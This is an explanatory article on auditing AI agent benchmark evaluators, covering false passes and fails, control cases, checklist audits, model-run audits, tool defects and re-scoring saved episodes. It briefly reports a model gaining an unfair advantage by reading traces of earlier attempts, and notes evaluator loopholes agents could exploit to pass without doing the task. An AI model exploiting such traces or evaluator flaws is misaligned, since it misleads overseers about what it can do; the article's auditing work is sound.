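# Auditing an AI Evaluator Against Its Task

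## Tasks, episodes and evaluators

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads messages, calls tools (such as a database query or a payment function), receives the results and picks its next action. Developers and outside researchers test how good an agent is with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The evaluator, also called a grader, scorer or verifier, makes that decision. It may be a script, a set of tests, a second language model or a person.

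Readers usually see the result as one percentage. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe such a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of what the agent can do. They reviewed 150 recorded failures and judged 15.3% of the fail verdicts wrong. Auditing an evaluator means checking its verdicts against what the tasks required, using saved records of past attempts, and doing so requires knowing the parts of the pipeline.

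### How an attempt becomes a score

The pipeline starts with the task text, which is the instruction the agent receives and any rules that apply. A shop's agent might get a customer's message asking for a 40-dollar refund on a lamp, plus two pages of refund policy. The agent acts in an environment, which is everything it can read or change, such as a database, a file system or a website. In customer-service benchmarks, another language model often plays the customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in business software, gives a typical specification. Each task has a user goal, a starting state and a contract that a program can check. Every attempt begins in a freshly reset environment, and the simulated customer responds to what the agent has just written instead of following a script. The reset matters because an agent can exploit what earlier attempts leave behind. According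 to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading traces of earlier attempts in the code's version history.

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the starting state until the agent stops or something stops it. Its record consists of messages, tool calls and their results, the final state of the environment, timing, and errors. What the agent says may not match the final state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

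The evaluator turns the record into a verdict. A compact notation comes from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a paper on generating evaluators automatically. Write $\mathcal{E}_0$ for the starting state, $\tau$ for the sequence of messages and tool calls, and $\mathcal{E}_f$ for the final state. An evaluator $V$ that sees all of these computes

$$v = V(\tau, \mathcal{E}_0, \mathcal{E}_f) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{fail}, \text{unknown}\},$$

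where "unknown" is the right verdict if the record establishes neither success nor failure. Many evaluators see less. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the evaluators that Zhang and colleagues generated receive the messages and the database before and after. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs bugs in real software projects, they receive only the repaired code, and from that nobody could find out whether the agent ran a command it had orders to avoid. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, define evaluation in general as a mapping from admissible evidence to judgments. On that definition, giving the same rule different evidence makes a different evaluator.

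A reporting rule then turns the verdicts on all the episodes into the published score. The simplest rule divides passes by episodes, but even that requires deciding how to count episodes with unknown verdicts and episodes that crashed. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses "reporting rule" more broadly, to include grading as well. The narrower sense is more useful for an audit because it separates a mistake about one episode from a decision about how to count.

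### Kinds of evaluator

An evaluator that compares final states checks the database or files the agent left against the state a correct attempt would produce. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, does this with records in the business software ServiceNow. Other evaluators run tests on the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified runs the project's test suite on the agent's code, and the attempt passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others break.

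Answer matching compares the agent's text with a reference, either as a whole or by searching for a phrase. It is cheap to run and is the most common method for language models generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found exact matching in 81.3% of them, judging models in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0% (some benchmarks use several methods). Matching is also brittle. Anthropic reports a checker that penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference was 96.124991 followed by more digits. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer-checkers, found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures on the inputs it was meant to handle.

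A judging model reads all or part of the record and grades it against written criteria. It can grade open-ended work that a script could not, but its verdicts can vary from run to run. Anthropic advises calibrating it against human experts and letting it answer "Unknown". Human review is slow and expensive, and its main use is to check the other methods.

Many tasks combine several of these. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of a refund conversation in which a judging model rates empathy and clarity, and a state check confirms that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". Another check requires tool calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation. The conversation is also limited to ten turns. When an episode must pass every check, each added check is another way for a good episode to fail, but leaving one out may let a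 bad episode pass.

### An invented example: 100 refund requests

This example and its numbers are fictional. A shop gives an agent 100 refund requests, each in a separate episode. Under the shop's policy, the agent may grant a refund only for an order under 30 days old. The money must go to the original card, the customer must confirm the amount first, and nothing else in the shop's records may change. The agent must decline all other requests.

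Real benchmarks contain similar rules. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail task whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, so a customer who paid for a tablet by gift card cannot have the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. Real agents also get payment details wrong. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 episodes on nine benchmarks and, searching logs with the help of a language model, found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Zhang and colleagues use the duty to get the customer's confirmation as an example of an obligation that is in the company's policy but not in the task statement, which makes it easy for an evaluator's author to miss.

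The shop's evaluator is simpler than its policy. When a refund is due, it checks that the right order is marked "refunded" for the right amount. When the agent should decline, it searches for one fixed phrase. It reports 60 passes and 40 fails, so the native score (the score before any audit) is 60%.

The evaluator never ran on ten of the 40 episodes marked as fails. These episodes were ungraded, and the software that stores the results recorded them as fails. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) also reports ungraded episodes on a public leaderboard. The shop's evaluator therefore examined 90 episodes, passing 60 and failing 30.

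### False passes and false fails

Suppose that in one of the 100 episodes, the agent refunds the right order for the right amount, but to a card other than the one the customer paid with, and the evaluator passes the episode. This is a false pass (a false positive in statistics), which is a pass given to an episode that did not meet the task's obligations. In another episode, the order is 45 days old and the agent politely declines in its own words, without the fixed phrase, so the evaluator fails the episode. This is a false fail (a false negative), which is a fail given to an episode that met the obligations.

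Both terms are defined by what the task demands, which may not be what would please the customer most. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem on τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and that the loophole gave the user a better solution. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether the policy, as the agent received it, permitted the move.

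The two kinds of error can cancel. Leaving unknowns aside, let $P$ be the number of reported passes, $F_p$ the number of false passes and $F_f$ the number of false fails. The number of episodes that really succeeded is

$$S = P - F_p + F_f.$$

If $F_p = F_f$, the total is correct however many verdicts are wrong. With 60 passes and 40 fails, an evaluator could make 40 errors of each kind and still give the correct score of 60%, even though 80 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong.

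Anything that extreme is unlikely, but milder versions do occur. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm carrying and delivering a ball, includes an audit of its own scoring sheet against recordings of the episodes. The audit changed 16 successes to failures and 6 failures to successes, so 22 pass-or-fail entries had been wrong, although the total number of successes fell by only 10. Some of the errors were clerical. In five pairs of adjacent rows, somebody had entered a result one row off or swapped two labels, and swapping a success with a failure doesn't change the total.

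Liu saw something similar after re-scoring 800 saved airline episodes from τ²-bench under newer criteria. Of the verdicts, 77 flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. No model's score moved by more than 7 points, but two models switched places in the ranking. These flips measure disagreement between two versions of an evaluator, and some of the newer verdicts may also be wrong.

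Whether an evaluator's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out is partly luck, because it depends on the behavior of the agent under test. Suppose two agents each meet every obligation in 60 of 100 episodes. In 15 of those 60, each agent properly refuses a request in its own words, and the evaluator fails it. The first agent also refunds the wrong card in 15 other episodes, which the evaluator passes, so it scores 60%. The evaluator catches all of the second agent's real failures, so that agent scores 45%. The agents are equally good by the shop's policy, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from the evaluator.

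How much each error matters depends on how people use the verdicts. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) counts 24 false negatives and 2 false positives among the defects in its own evaluators. It points out that a false fail deprives the agent of credit, whereas false passes can limit the gains from resampling, which means running an agent repeatedly and keeping an attempt that passes. Zhang and colleagues worry that a system that improves itself by keeping whichever version gets better verdicts will optimise for any flaw in the evaluator. Resampling and self-improvement both depend on individual verdicts, so a correct total does not prevent either problem.

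### Three questions about a score

Even if every verdict is correct, the 100 refund requests may not test an ability that anyone cares about, such as competence at customer service. This is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing that Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a stricter condition for agents, called task validity, under which a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability.

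Whether the evaluator measures the task is a separate question. Zhu and colleagues say an evaluator has outcome validity when a positive result indicates success at the task. SWE-bench Verified lacks this validity whenever an incorrect repair passes because the tests miss an edge case. The refund evaluator lacks it when it passes a refund that went to the wrong card.

Task validity and outcome validity are not always easy to separate. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed tasks in which the right response was to recognise and reject an impossible request. Zhu and colleagues class this as a problem of task validity. It could equally be classed as a problem with the evaluator, which accepted an empty response when the task required a rejection.

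An evaluator may also fail to run as written. Even if the scoring rule is faultless, the program may crash halfway, misread a file or never start. Liu takes the scoring rule as given and examines only whether the software applied it. Liu observes that a benchmark can satisfy the checklist of Zhu and colleagues while its leaderboard has every fault of this kind that Liu found.

Such faults are hard to spot because a missing verdict is often recorded as an ordinary zero. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written evaluators, distinguishes valid passes and valid fails from "no valid decision", which covers time-outs, crashes and garbled output. But if an evaluator catches its own internal error and returns a fail, the benchmark still counts that as a valid decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, written for its evaluation software, classifies failures by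 their source. An agent that ignores the required answer format is marked "incorrect". If a judging model produces a verdict that the software cannot read, the episode stays unscored, and a bug in the scoring code is logged as an error.

An auditor takes the task as given and checks whether the evaluator measures that task and whether the evaluator ran. Failures of these two checks need different repairs. Somebody has to run the existing code on the saved records to grade the ten ungraded refund episodes. Rerunning that code on the wrong-card refunds would reproduce the false passes, so somebody has to compare the code with the policy and then change it.

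## Checking the scoring code against the written task

An auditor can compare the scoring code with the written task before opening any records. This requires the text the agent received, the code, and any reference answers the code relies on. The auditor first lists the task's obligations, meaning each thing it demands, forbids or makes conditional, in words precise enough to check. The auditor then lists every condition in the code that can change a verdict and matches these checks to the obligations. Any obligation left without a check allows false passes, while checks that match no obligation cause false fails.

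### Matching obligations to checks

For the shop's refund agent, the two lists pair up as follows.

| What the task or policy requires | What the scoring code checks | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the right order | The order has the status "refunded" | None |
| Refund the right amount | The amount matches | None |
| Send the money to the original card | Nothing | False pass |
| Refund only after the customer confirms the amount | Nothing | False pass |
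| Change nothing else in the shop's records | Nothing | False pass |
| Decline if the order is 30 days old or more | Only the phrase in the next row | False pass, if the agent also pays out |
| Nothing | The reply contains one fixed phrase | False fail |

The policy requires the agent to refuse but doesn't specify any wording, so the evaluator has no basis for requiring a fixed phrase. The phrase test is also too lax, because the evaluator never checks the database on requests that the agent should decline. An agent that writes the phrase and then refunds the 45-day-old order anyway will pass.

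The shop's score stays at 60% for now, because the table shows which errors the evaluator can make, and only the records can show how often it made them. The table does narrow down which records to check. Any refunds to the wrong card that were falsely passed will be among the 60 passes, and any polite refusals that were falsely failed for using other words will be among the 30 fails that the evaluator itself issued.

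Making the first list takes judgment, because obligations may be scattered over the task statement, the policy and the tool documentation. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) usefully ties each requirement to a quotation with its file and line, and a program confirms that the quotation occurs there. The paper also records whether the agent could see the text, whether it was only a maintainer's comment in the code, or whether the auditor supplied the requirement. This matters because an agent can't be held to a rule that exists only in a code comment it never saw. Some rules also need interpretation. "Nothing else in the shop's records may change", read literally, would forbid the log entry that the refund creates, so the auditor has to write down a narrower reading.

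In real benchmarks, a check often tests something other than what the task requires. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structures, but the evaluation script searches the output for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts missed this defect in several rounds of review, and the creators later confirmed it.

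A requirement missing from the written task may also be in the reference answer, where someone reading only the scoring code won't see it. One task in BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is to find all significantly differentially expressed genes, but the reference program first drops two samples that are never mentioned in the instruction. Even if the scoring code compares the results perfectly, it compares them with the answer to a different question. So the auditor has to list the choices in the reference solution as well as the checks in the scoring code.

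At worst, the answer key contradicts the policy. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, partly because some answer keys include flight cancellations that the policy forbids. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking the policy.

### Control cases

Code may not do what it appears to do when read, so the auditor can also run it on control cases, which are episodes built or chosen because the auditor knows the right verdict in advance. The auditor writes the messages and the final database by hand and passes them to the evaluator, without running an agent. This can take little code and computation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a pipeline that audits three benchmarks by replaying their own scoring code without calling a language model, and connecting τ-bench to it took 196 lines of code.

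If the expected verdict for a control case is right and the evaluator gets the case wrong, something is definitely broken. When the evaluator gets it right, the auditor has learned only about that case and perhaps others very like it.

A reference solution must pass. If it fails, either nobody can solve the task as scored or the environment has changed since its release. The environment changed for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use whose evaluators depend partly on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and that this made the benchmark understate one agent's performance on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Regularly running an automatic reference solver would probably have exposed the breakage, but OSWorld didn't have one.

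A passing reference solution does not prove that the evaluator matches the task, because the same person often writes both the solution and the evaluator and may make the same mistake in each. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *DMAIC-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent analyses industrial data and must sometimes stop because the data cannot support the next step. Every reference solution scores 1.000, and an agent that does nothing scores 0.000. They note that these scores show that the scorer agrees with the reference solutions, but cannot exclude the possibility that both misapply a rule. They therefore asked experts to confirm the underlying labels.

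An agent that does nothing must fail wherever the task requires action. This includes requests it should decline, because it must still tell the customer that it is declining. The refund evaluator correctly fails this agent on all 100 requests. When a refund is due, no order has the status "refunded", and when one isn't, the fixed phrase is missing. This shows that an agent has to do something to pass, but it doesn't show that the evaluator checks for the right action.

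The evaluator must also pass a valid solution that differs from the reference. For the shop, the auditor writes an episode in which the agent declines the 45-day-old order in its own words. The evaluator fails it, which proves that the code can produce false fails. A pass would not have ruled them out, because another wording might still have failed. People who did not write the evaluator are a good source of other valid solutions. After an expert review, Peng and colleagues revised their scorer to accept Welch's method, a standard statistical method for groups with unequal variances, when the agent declares it.

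The remaining controls are near-misses. The auditor takes a correct episode and breaks exactly one obligation, and the evaluator must then fail it. Breaking only one matters, because if an episode breaks two and fails, nobody knows which check caught it. For the shop, the auditor could write four near-misses:

- a refund of the right amount to a different card;
- a refund before the customer has confirmed;
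- a correct refund plus an unrequested change to the customer's delivery address;
- the fixed phrase followed by a refund of the 45-day-old order.

The evaluator passes all four. It does catch a fifth, a refund of 41 dollars where 40 were due.

A near-miss would have revealed a flaw in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The evaluator looked for the SLEEP command in the database log, but a query can contain that command without executing it. According to Zhu and colleagues, agents could therefore pass by adding the command anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

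Near-misses may also not cover every form of a violation. An evaluator that catches a refund to the wrong card may miss one split between two cards. More seriously, the auditor builds near-misses from the list of obligations, so an obligation missing from the list gets no near-miss either.

The controls also have to run again after every repair. Suppose somebody deletes the refund evaluator's phrase check to stop the false fails, without replacing it. The second valid solution now passes, but an agent that does nothing also passes on every request it should decline.

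### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

τ-bench had exactly that flaw. Its evaluator compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, also looks for required text in the agent's replies. One task has a customer ask to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and, if it is non-refundable, deny the request. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, and the task lists no required text, so an agent that returns immediately satisfies the evaluator.

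Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on the model GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. τ-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task, but this does not expose the problem. The rate tends to fall for real agents as $k$ grows, while the do-nothing agent stays at 38% on the airline tasks for any $k$. Another trivial agent, which prints all the data it can find, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some of the required texts were as short as "4".

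The result comes from work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist has 43 items and draws on 17 benchmarks used at leading AI companies, as ddkang explains in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. It has separate parts for task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The task validity items include whether the environment resets between tasks and whether the agent can reach the answers.

The items on outcome validity depend on the evaluator's method. Three apply to an evaluator that compares final states, and each has a matching control case. The expected states should include every state that a successful attempt could reach (tested by a second valid solution). The comparison should cover things the agent should not have changed (tested by a near-miss with an extra change). Trivial changes should not be enough to pass (tested by the do-nothing agent).

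Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Their item-by-item assessments also show that developers rarely publish control cases. Six of the ten benchmarks had something that could serve as an automatic reference solver, but only GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, reported a result for anything like a trivial agent (a search engine). τ-bench was one of the six, but its reference solutions did not reveal that an agent could pass without acting.

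The main text of the checklist paper classes the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, but its detailed assessment of τ-bench gives full marks for task validity and deducts points under outcome validity for the empty expected answers. The second classification is more useful to an auditor because the task is reasonable and the fix is to add a check. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 as τ³-bench and now mark the original repository as outdated.

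### Audits by language models

Applying a checklist to thousands of tasks by hand is slow, and in 2026 several groups used language models to do it. BenchGuard, a system by Tu and colleagues, puts a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings into a single prompt. The model checks each against the others and merges findings that the same fix would resolve. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than $15.

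*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents COBA (component-based benchmark auditing), which treats a task as four connected parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. COBA uses fixed rules and a language model to look for mismatches between the parts. Suh and colleagues report that it closely matches expert reviewers and finds problems that people have trouble catching by hand.

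*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), the largest of these efforts. One agent downloads a benchmark and arranges its files in a standard form. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects each task with command-line tools. It attributes each problem it finds to the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, grades it as minor or major, cites supporting files and suggests a repair. ABA can work from the task files alone or also read records of past attempts.

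ABA checked 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks using only the task files, and found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. Another 15.1% had only minor issues. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The 25.7% figure is the share of tasks flagged with a major issue, not the rate of wrong verdicts. It includes unclear instructions and broken environments as well as bad evaluators; in mathematics, instructions account for 65% of the major issues. A defective check produces a wrong verdict only when an agent's attempt triggers the defect. Some findings are also wrong. In a manual review of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, 73% were correct under a strict standard and 91% were at least partly correct. If the strict figure held everywhere and each flagged task had one finding, about 19% of tasks would have a real major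 issue. But many flagged tasks have several findings, and ABA misses some defects, so the true share could well be higher.

The best evidence on what ABA misses comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Its maintainers had independently proposed repairs, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 issues. ABA, this time with access to records of past attempts, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. On benchmarks that ABA audited both with and without records, the files-only audit gave a major rating to an average of only 53% of the tasks that the audit with records rated as major. Comparing the text with the code takes little effort and is a reasonable place to start, but a clean result is therefore weak evidence that a task is sound.

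It is less clear how far such defects distort published results. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re instead repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). Repairing tasks is the better test, because dropping them also raises scores if the flagged tasks happen to be the hard ones. On this benchmark, at least, the defects affected estimates of how good an agent is more than comparisons between agents.

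Other automated systems, such as the one in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), search for evaluators that an agent could exploit to score well without doing the task.

### Whether the tools do what they document

All of this assumes that the tools work. Suppose the shop's refund tool sets an order's status to "refunded" and returns a success message but never credits any card. The evaluator reads the correct status, and the table of obligations and checks is the same as it would be if the tool worked.

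Bellibatlu and colleagues test this layer. For each tool, they use its documentation to write a contract, which is a file of requirements that a program can check. The requirements cover what must be true before a call, what the call must change, what it must leave alone and which inputs must make a difference. The checker starts a fresh environment, saves its state, calls the tool, saves the state again and checks the two states against the contract.

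Their clearest worked example is a τ²-bench tool that adds data to a customer's phone plan. The documentation requires the line's status to be "Active". The checker found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 gigabytes for it. The tool should have returned an error, but it added the data and created a draft bill for 80 dollars. Somebody had commented out the code that enforces the rule, so it never ran.

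To test whether the evaluator would detect this, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose reference solution uses this tool. In each, they suspended the line just before the purchase and resumed it just after. The benchmark's evaluator wrongly passed all 1,120 of these constructed episodes, which are in effect near-misses. After they repaired the tool to refuse the purchase, the evaluator failed all 1,120. However, no reference solution uses the tool on a suspended line, and nobody has measured how often real agents do. The experiment therefore proves that the error is possible, but its effect on published scores is unknown.

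MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record, has a more consequential mismatch. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the tool returns a message that the request "executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The evaluator treats the success message as evidence, and none of the evaluators for the 150 tasks that require an action reads the record back. The published success rates on those tasks, which go up to 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent sent a request with the right contents. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider simplification harmless if the interface discloses it to the agent.

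They examined 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven tool defects, plus the problem with MedAgentBench's evaluator. They chose some of these benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, so the total doesn't measure how common such defects are. They then examined all 25 tools that change something in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use and security, and found that at least five don't behave as documented. One is supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears in the results of both functions that list events.

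The running checker mostly confirmed problems that had already been found by other means. People reading source code discovered seven of the eight original problems, and a simple scan of the code discovered the other. The cancelled event was the only defect the checker found in code nobody had suspected. Bellibatlu and colleagues also planted defects to measure its reliability. All 25 of its flags on planted defects were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. Among planted defects in the real tools, it caught 11 and missed 33, leaving aside runs that crashed or gave no verdict. For 29 of the 33, the contract contained a relevant requirement, but no test call exposed the defect. A verdict that a tool conforms to its contract therefore means little more than that the tool passed a few test calls.

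### When the auditor misreads

A model auditing a benchmark can misread both the task and its scoring code. It might invent a requirement or overlook a line that already enforces one, and changes based on such mistakes could make the benchmark worse. In ABA's manual review, 9% of the major findings were not even partly correct. Models also miss many real problems. Tu and colleagues compared BenchGuard's findings on BIXBench with 24 issues that experts had corrected independently. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together identified 20, but they produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings.

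Human reviewers also make mistakes. The LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken* reports that each task in Terminal-Bench 2 had received an average of three hours of human review. Buchanan and colleagues still found 28 defective tasks in that benchmark. In the BIXBench comparison, all five models flagged the two samples that the reference program silently drops, which the experts had missed. In another task, the experts added an unnecessary format requirement, because the evaluator already accepted both formats. Tu and colleagues conclude that models should supply findings with cited evidence and that experts should decide on them.

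A misreading of the code is easy to settle by running it. To check a model's claim that the refund evaluator ignores the card, the auditor builds the near-miss with the wrong card and runs it. Running the code can't settle a misreading of the task, because the expected verdict on every control case already depends on somebody's reading of the text. Agreement between models helps only a little. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two model sessions write contracts separately for the same tools, and the resulting verdicts agreed in 98 of 99 comparisons on the tools for which the second session had seen no worked example. But both sessions used the same family of models, so they could easily share a misreading. If the policy leaves open whether an order's 30 days run from purchase or from delivery, the auditor has to ask the shop.

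## Re-scoring retained episodes

Comparing the scoring code with the policy showed which wrong verdicts the refund evaluator can give. To find out which ones it actually gave, the auditor has to re-score the saved records without running the agent. This takes far fewer resources than repeating the episodes. It also holds the agent's behaviour fixed, so any change in the score must come from the evaluation.

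The auditor can run an evaluator on the stored outputs, replay the stored actions in a fresh environment and check the result, or have a judging model read the transcript again. Each method needs different information from the record and can fail in different ways. Here, "replay" means executing the recorded tool calls with no model involved. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, notes that some authors use the word for feeding recorded inputs to a live model, whose outputs may differ from the recorded ones.

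### Running an evaluator on stored outputs

When re-scoring a retained episode, the evaluator reads what it would have read originally, such as the final database or the agent's answer. *Scoring Workflow*, from the documentation for UK AISI's evaluation software, describes a command that re-scores a saved log with either the original scorer or a new one. By default, it adds the new scores next to the old ones and writes a separate file. An auditor should keep that default, because overwriting the old scores prevents comparison with the new ones.

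The record must contain every field that the evaluator reads. If the final database is missing, poorly written code may treat it as empty and return a fail. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library that returns "unknown" and names the missing field when there is no state to check. With their rollout cards, Masters and colleagues propose what a record should preserve so that others can re-score it.

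The evaluator may also differ from the one that ran originally, even if it has the same name. UK AISI's reference page *inspect score* warns that the command runs code named in the log, which is a security risk with logs from strangers, and uses the model endpoint recorded there. If the scorer is a judging model, that endpoint may now serve a different model.

### Replaying the actions

If nobody saved the final state, the auditor can try to rebuild it. For a refund episode, this means loading the shop's database as it stood at the start, repeating each tool call in order, and running the evaluator on the result. The record must contain the starting state and every call with its arguments, including any calls by the simulated customer. It must also include the version of the tools and the values of anything else they depend on, such as the clock time or the seed of a random-number generator.

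Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how often replay works. They took all 71 failed episodes from an old set of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, and reran the saved code in fresh environments. They accepted a replay only if the printed outputs, database changes, verdict and test counts all matched the original twice. With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 episodes met this standard. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68.

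Most of the 26 extra cases were less serious than they look. In 25 of the 29 replays that failed under the documented settings, the first mismatch was the printed expiry of a login token. When Liu and Lu let the code continue past the mismatch, 24 of the 25 reached the recorded database and verdict, and the other never finished. The remaining four are more worrying, because their outputs and verdicts matched but their databases held different rows. An auditor who compared only verdicts would have accepted all four. Since every episode in the set was a failure, a replay could match the recorded verdict simply by failing.

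Two replays with matching databases can still differ in ways the database doesn't record. In one episode, two replays had passed every check. Liu and Lu then made the same password-reset call in both and got identical responses, but the calls wrote different data because the two random-number generators had reached different points. This difference matters to anyone who wants to continue the episode from the restored state, but not to an auditor who only scores the final state.

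Replay succeeds at a similar rate on code-repair tasks. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 80 of 111 SWE-bench episodes replayed exactly. In the other 31, the first mismatch came at a median of step 26 and was almost always in printed text, such as a random token, rather than in the files. The study dropped these episodes instead of patching them.

A replay system needs control cases as much as an evaluator does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test that restores each saved state five times and compares digital fingerprints of the copies. All 144 checks passed, and the test also caught all 45 small, deliberate changes, such as a dropped message. But the fingerprints cover only the snapshot's contents, so they can't reveal that the snapshot omits something.

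### Having a judge read the transcript again

A judging model needs the task text, the policy and a transcript detailed enough to check each obligation. Its most common problem is that it can be consistent but wrong. Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail episodes on τ²-bench for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. A judge that read each transcript twice repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In a different setting, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a judge given identical input eight times for each of 774 runs returned unanimous verdicts on 91.1% of them.

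The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so the 56.2% doesn't by itself show that the judge is at fault. Better evidence comes from 11 episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database against the policy, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy or the full transcript did not help. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. Eleven episodes is a small sample, and the rule used an answer from the benchmark that the judge didn't have. Even so, a transcript judge should not be the only check on forbidden changes when the record of database writes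 is available.

A judge can also appear to detect faults that its input does not reveal. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct episodes and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the episodes containing them. Its input was identical for these episodes and their clean originals, so it could not have been detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean episodes. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the rate on the faulty copies.

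The wording of the question matters too. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had judges assess saved episodes of two web agents on 300 tasks. When they changed the question for one judge from whether each task had probably succeeded to whether the record supported success, one agent's lead over the other fell from 8.33 to 1.33 percentage points, although the episodes and evidence were the same. For other judges and amounts of evidence the lead shrank less, in some cases by no more than chance could explain.

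Some of these disputes come from gaps in the record rather than from the judge. In one task, two agents had to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. One clicked the right product and the other clicked an item in the first row, but the record did not show each product's position in the grid. The judge passed both agents when asked what had probably happened, and neither when asked what the record supported. After Wang, Xue and colleagues added the saved page layout, the judge passed only the agent that had clicked the right product, whichever question it was asked.

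### A procedure for re-scoring

Whichever operation the auditor chooses, the order of work is the same.

The auditor fixes and records the exact versions of the evaluator code, task data, environment and judging model. Published papers seldom give enough detail to do this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight agent benchmark papers identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint of the contents. Several gave a named tag, but a maintainer can attach the same tag to new contents. Arora and colleagues' library computes a fingerprint for each scoring configuration, which helps an auditor notice that a recorded setting has changed, though matching fingerprints don't guarantee identical results.

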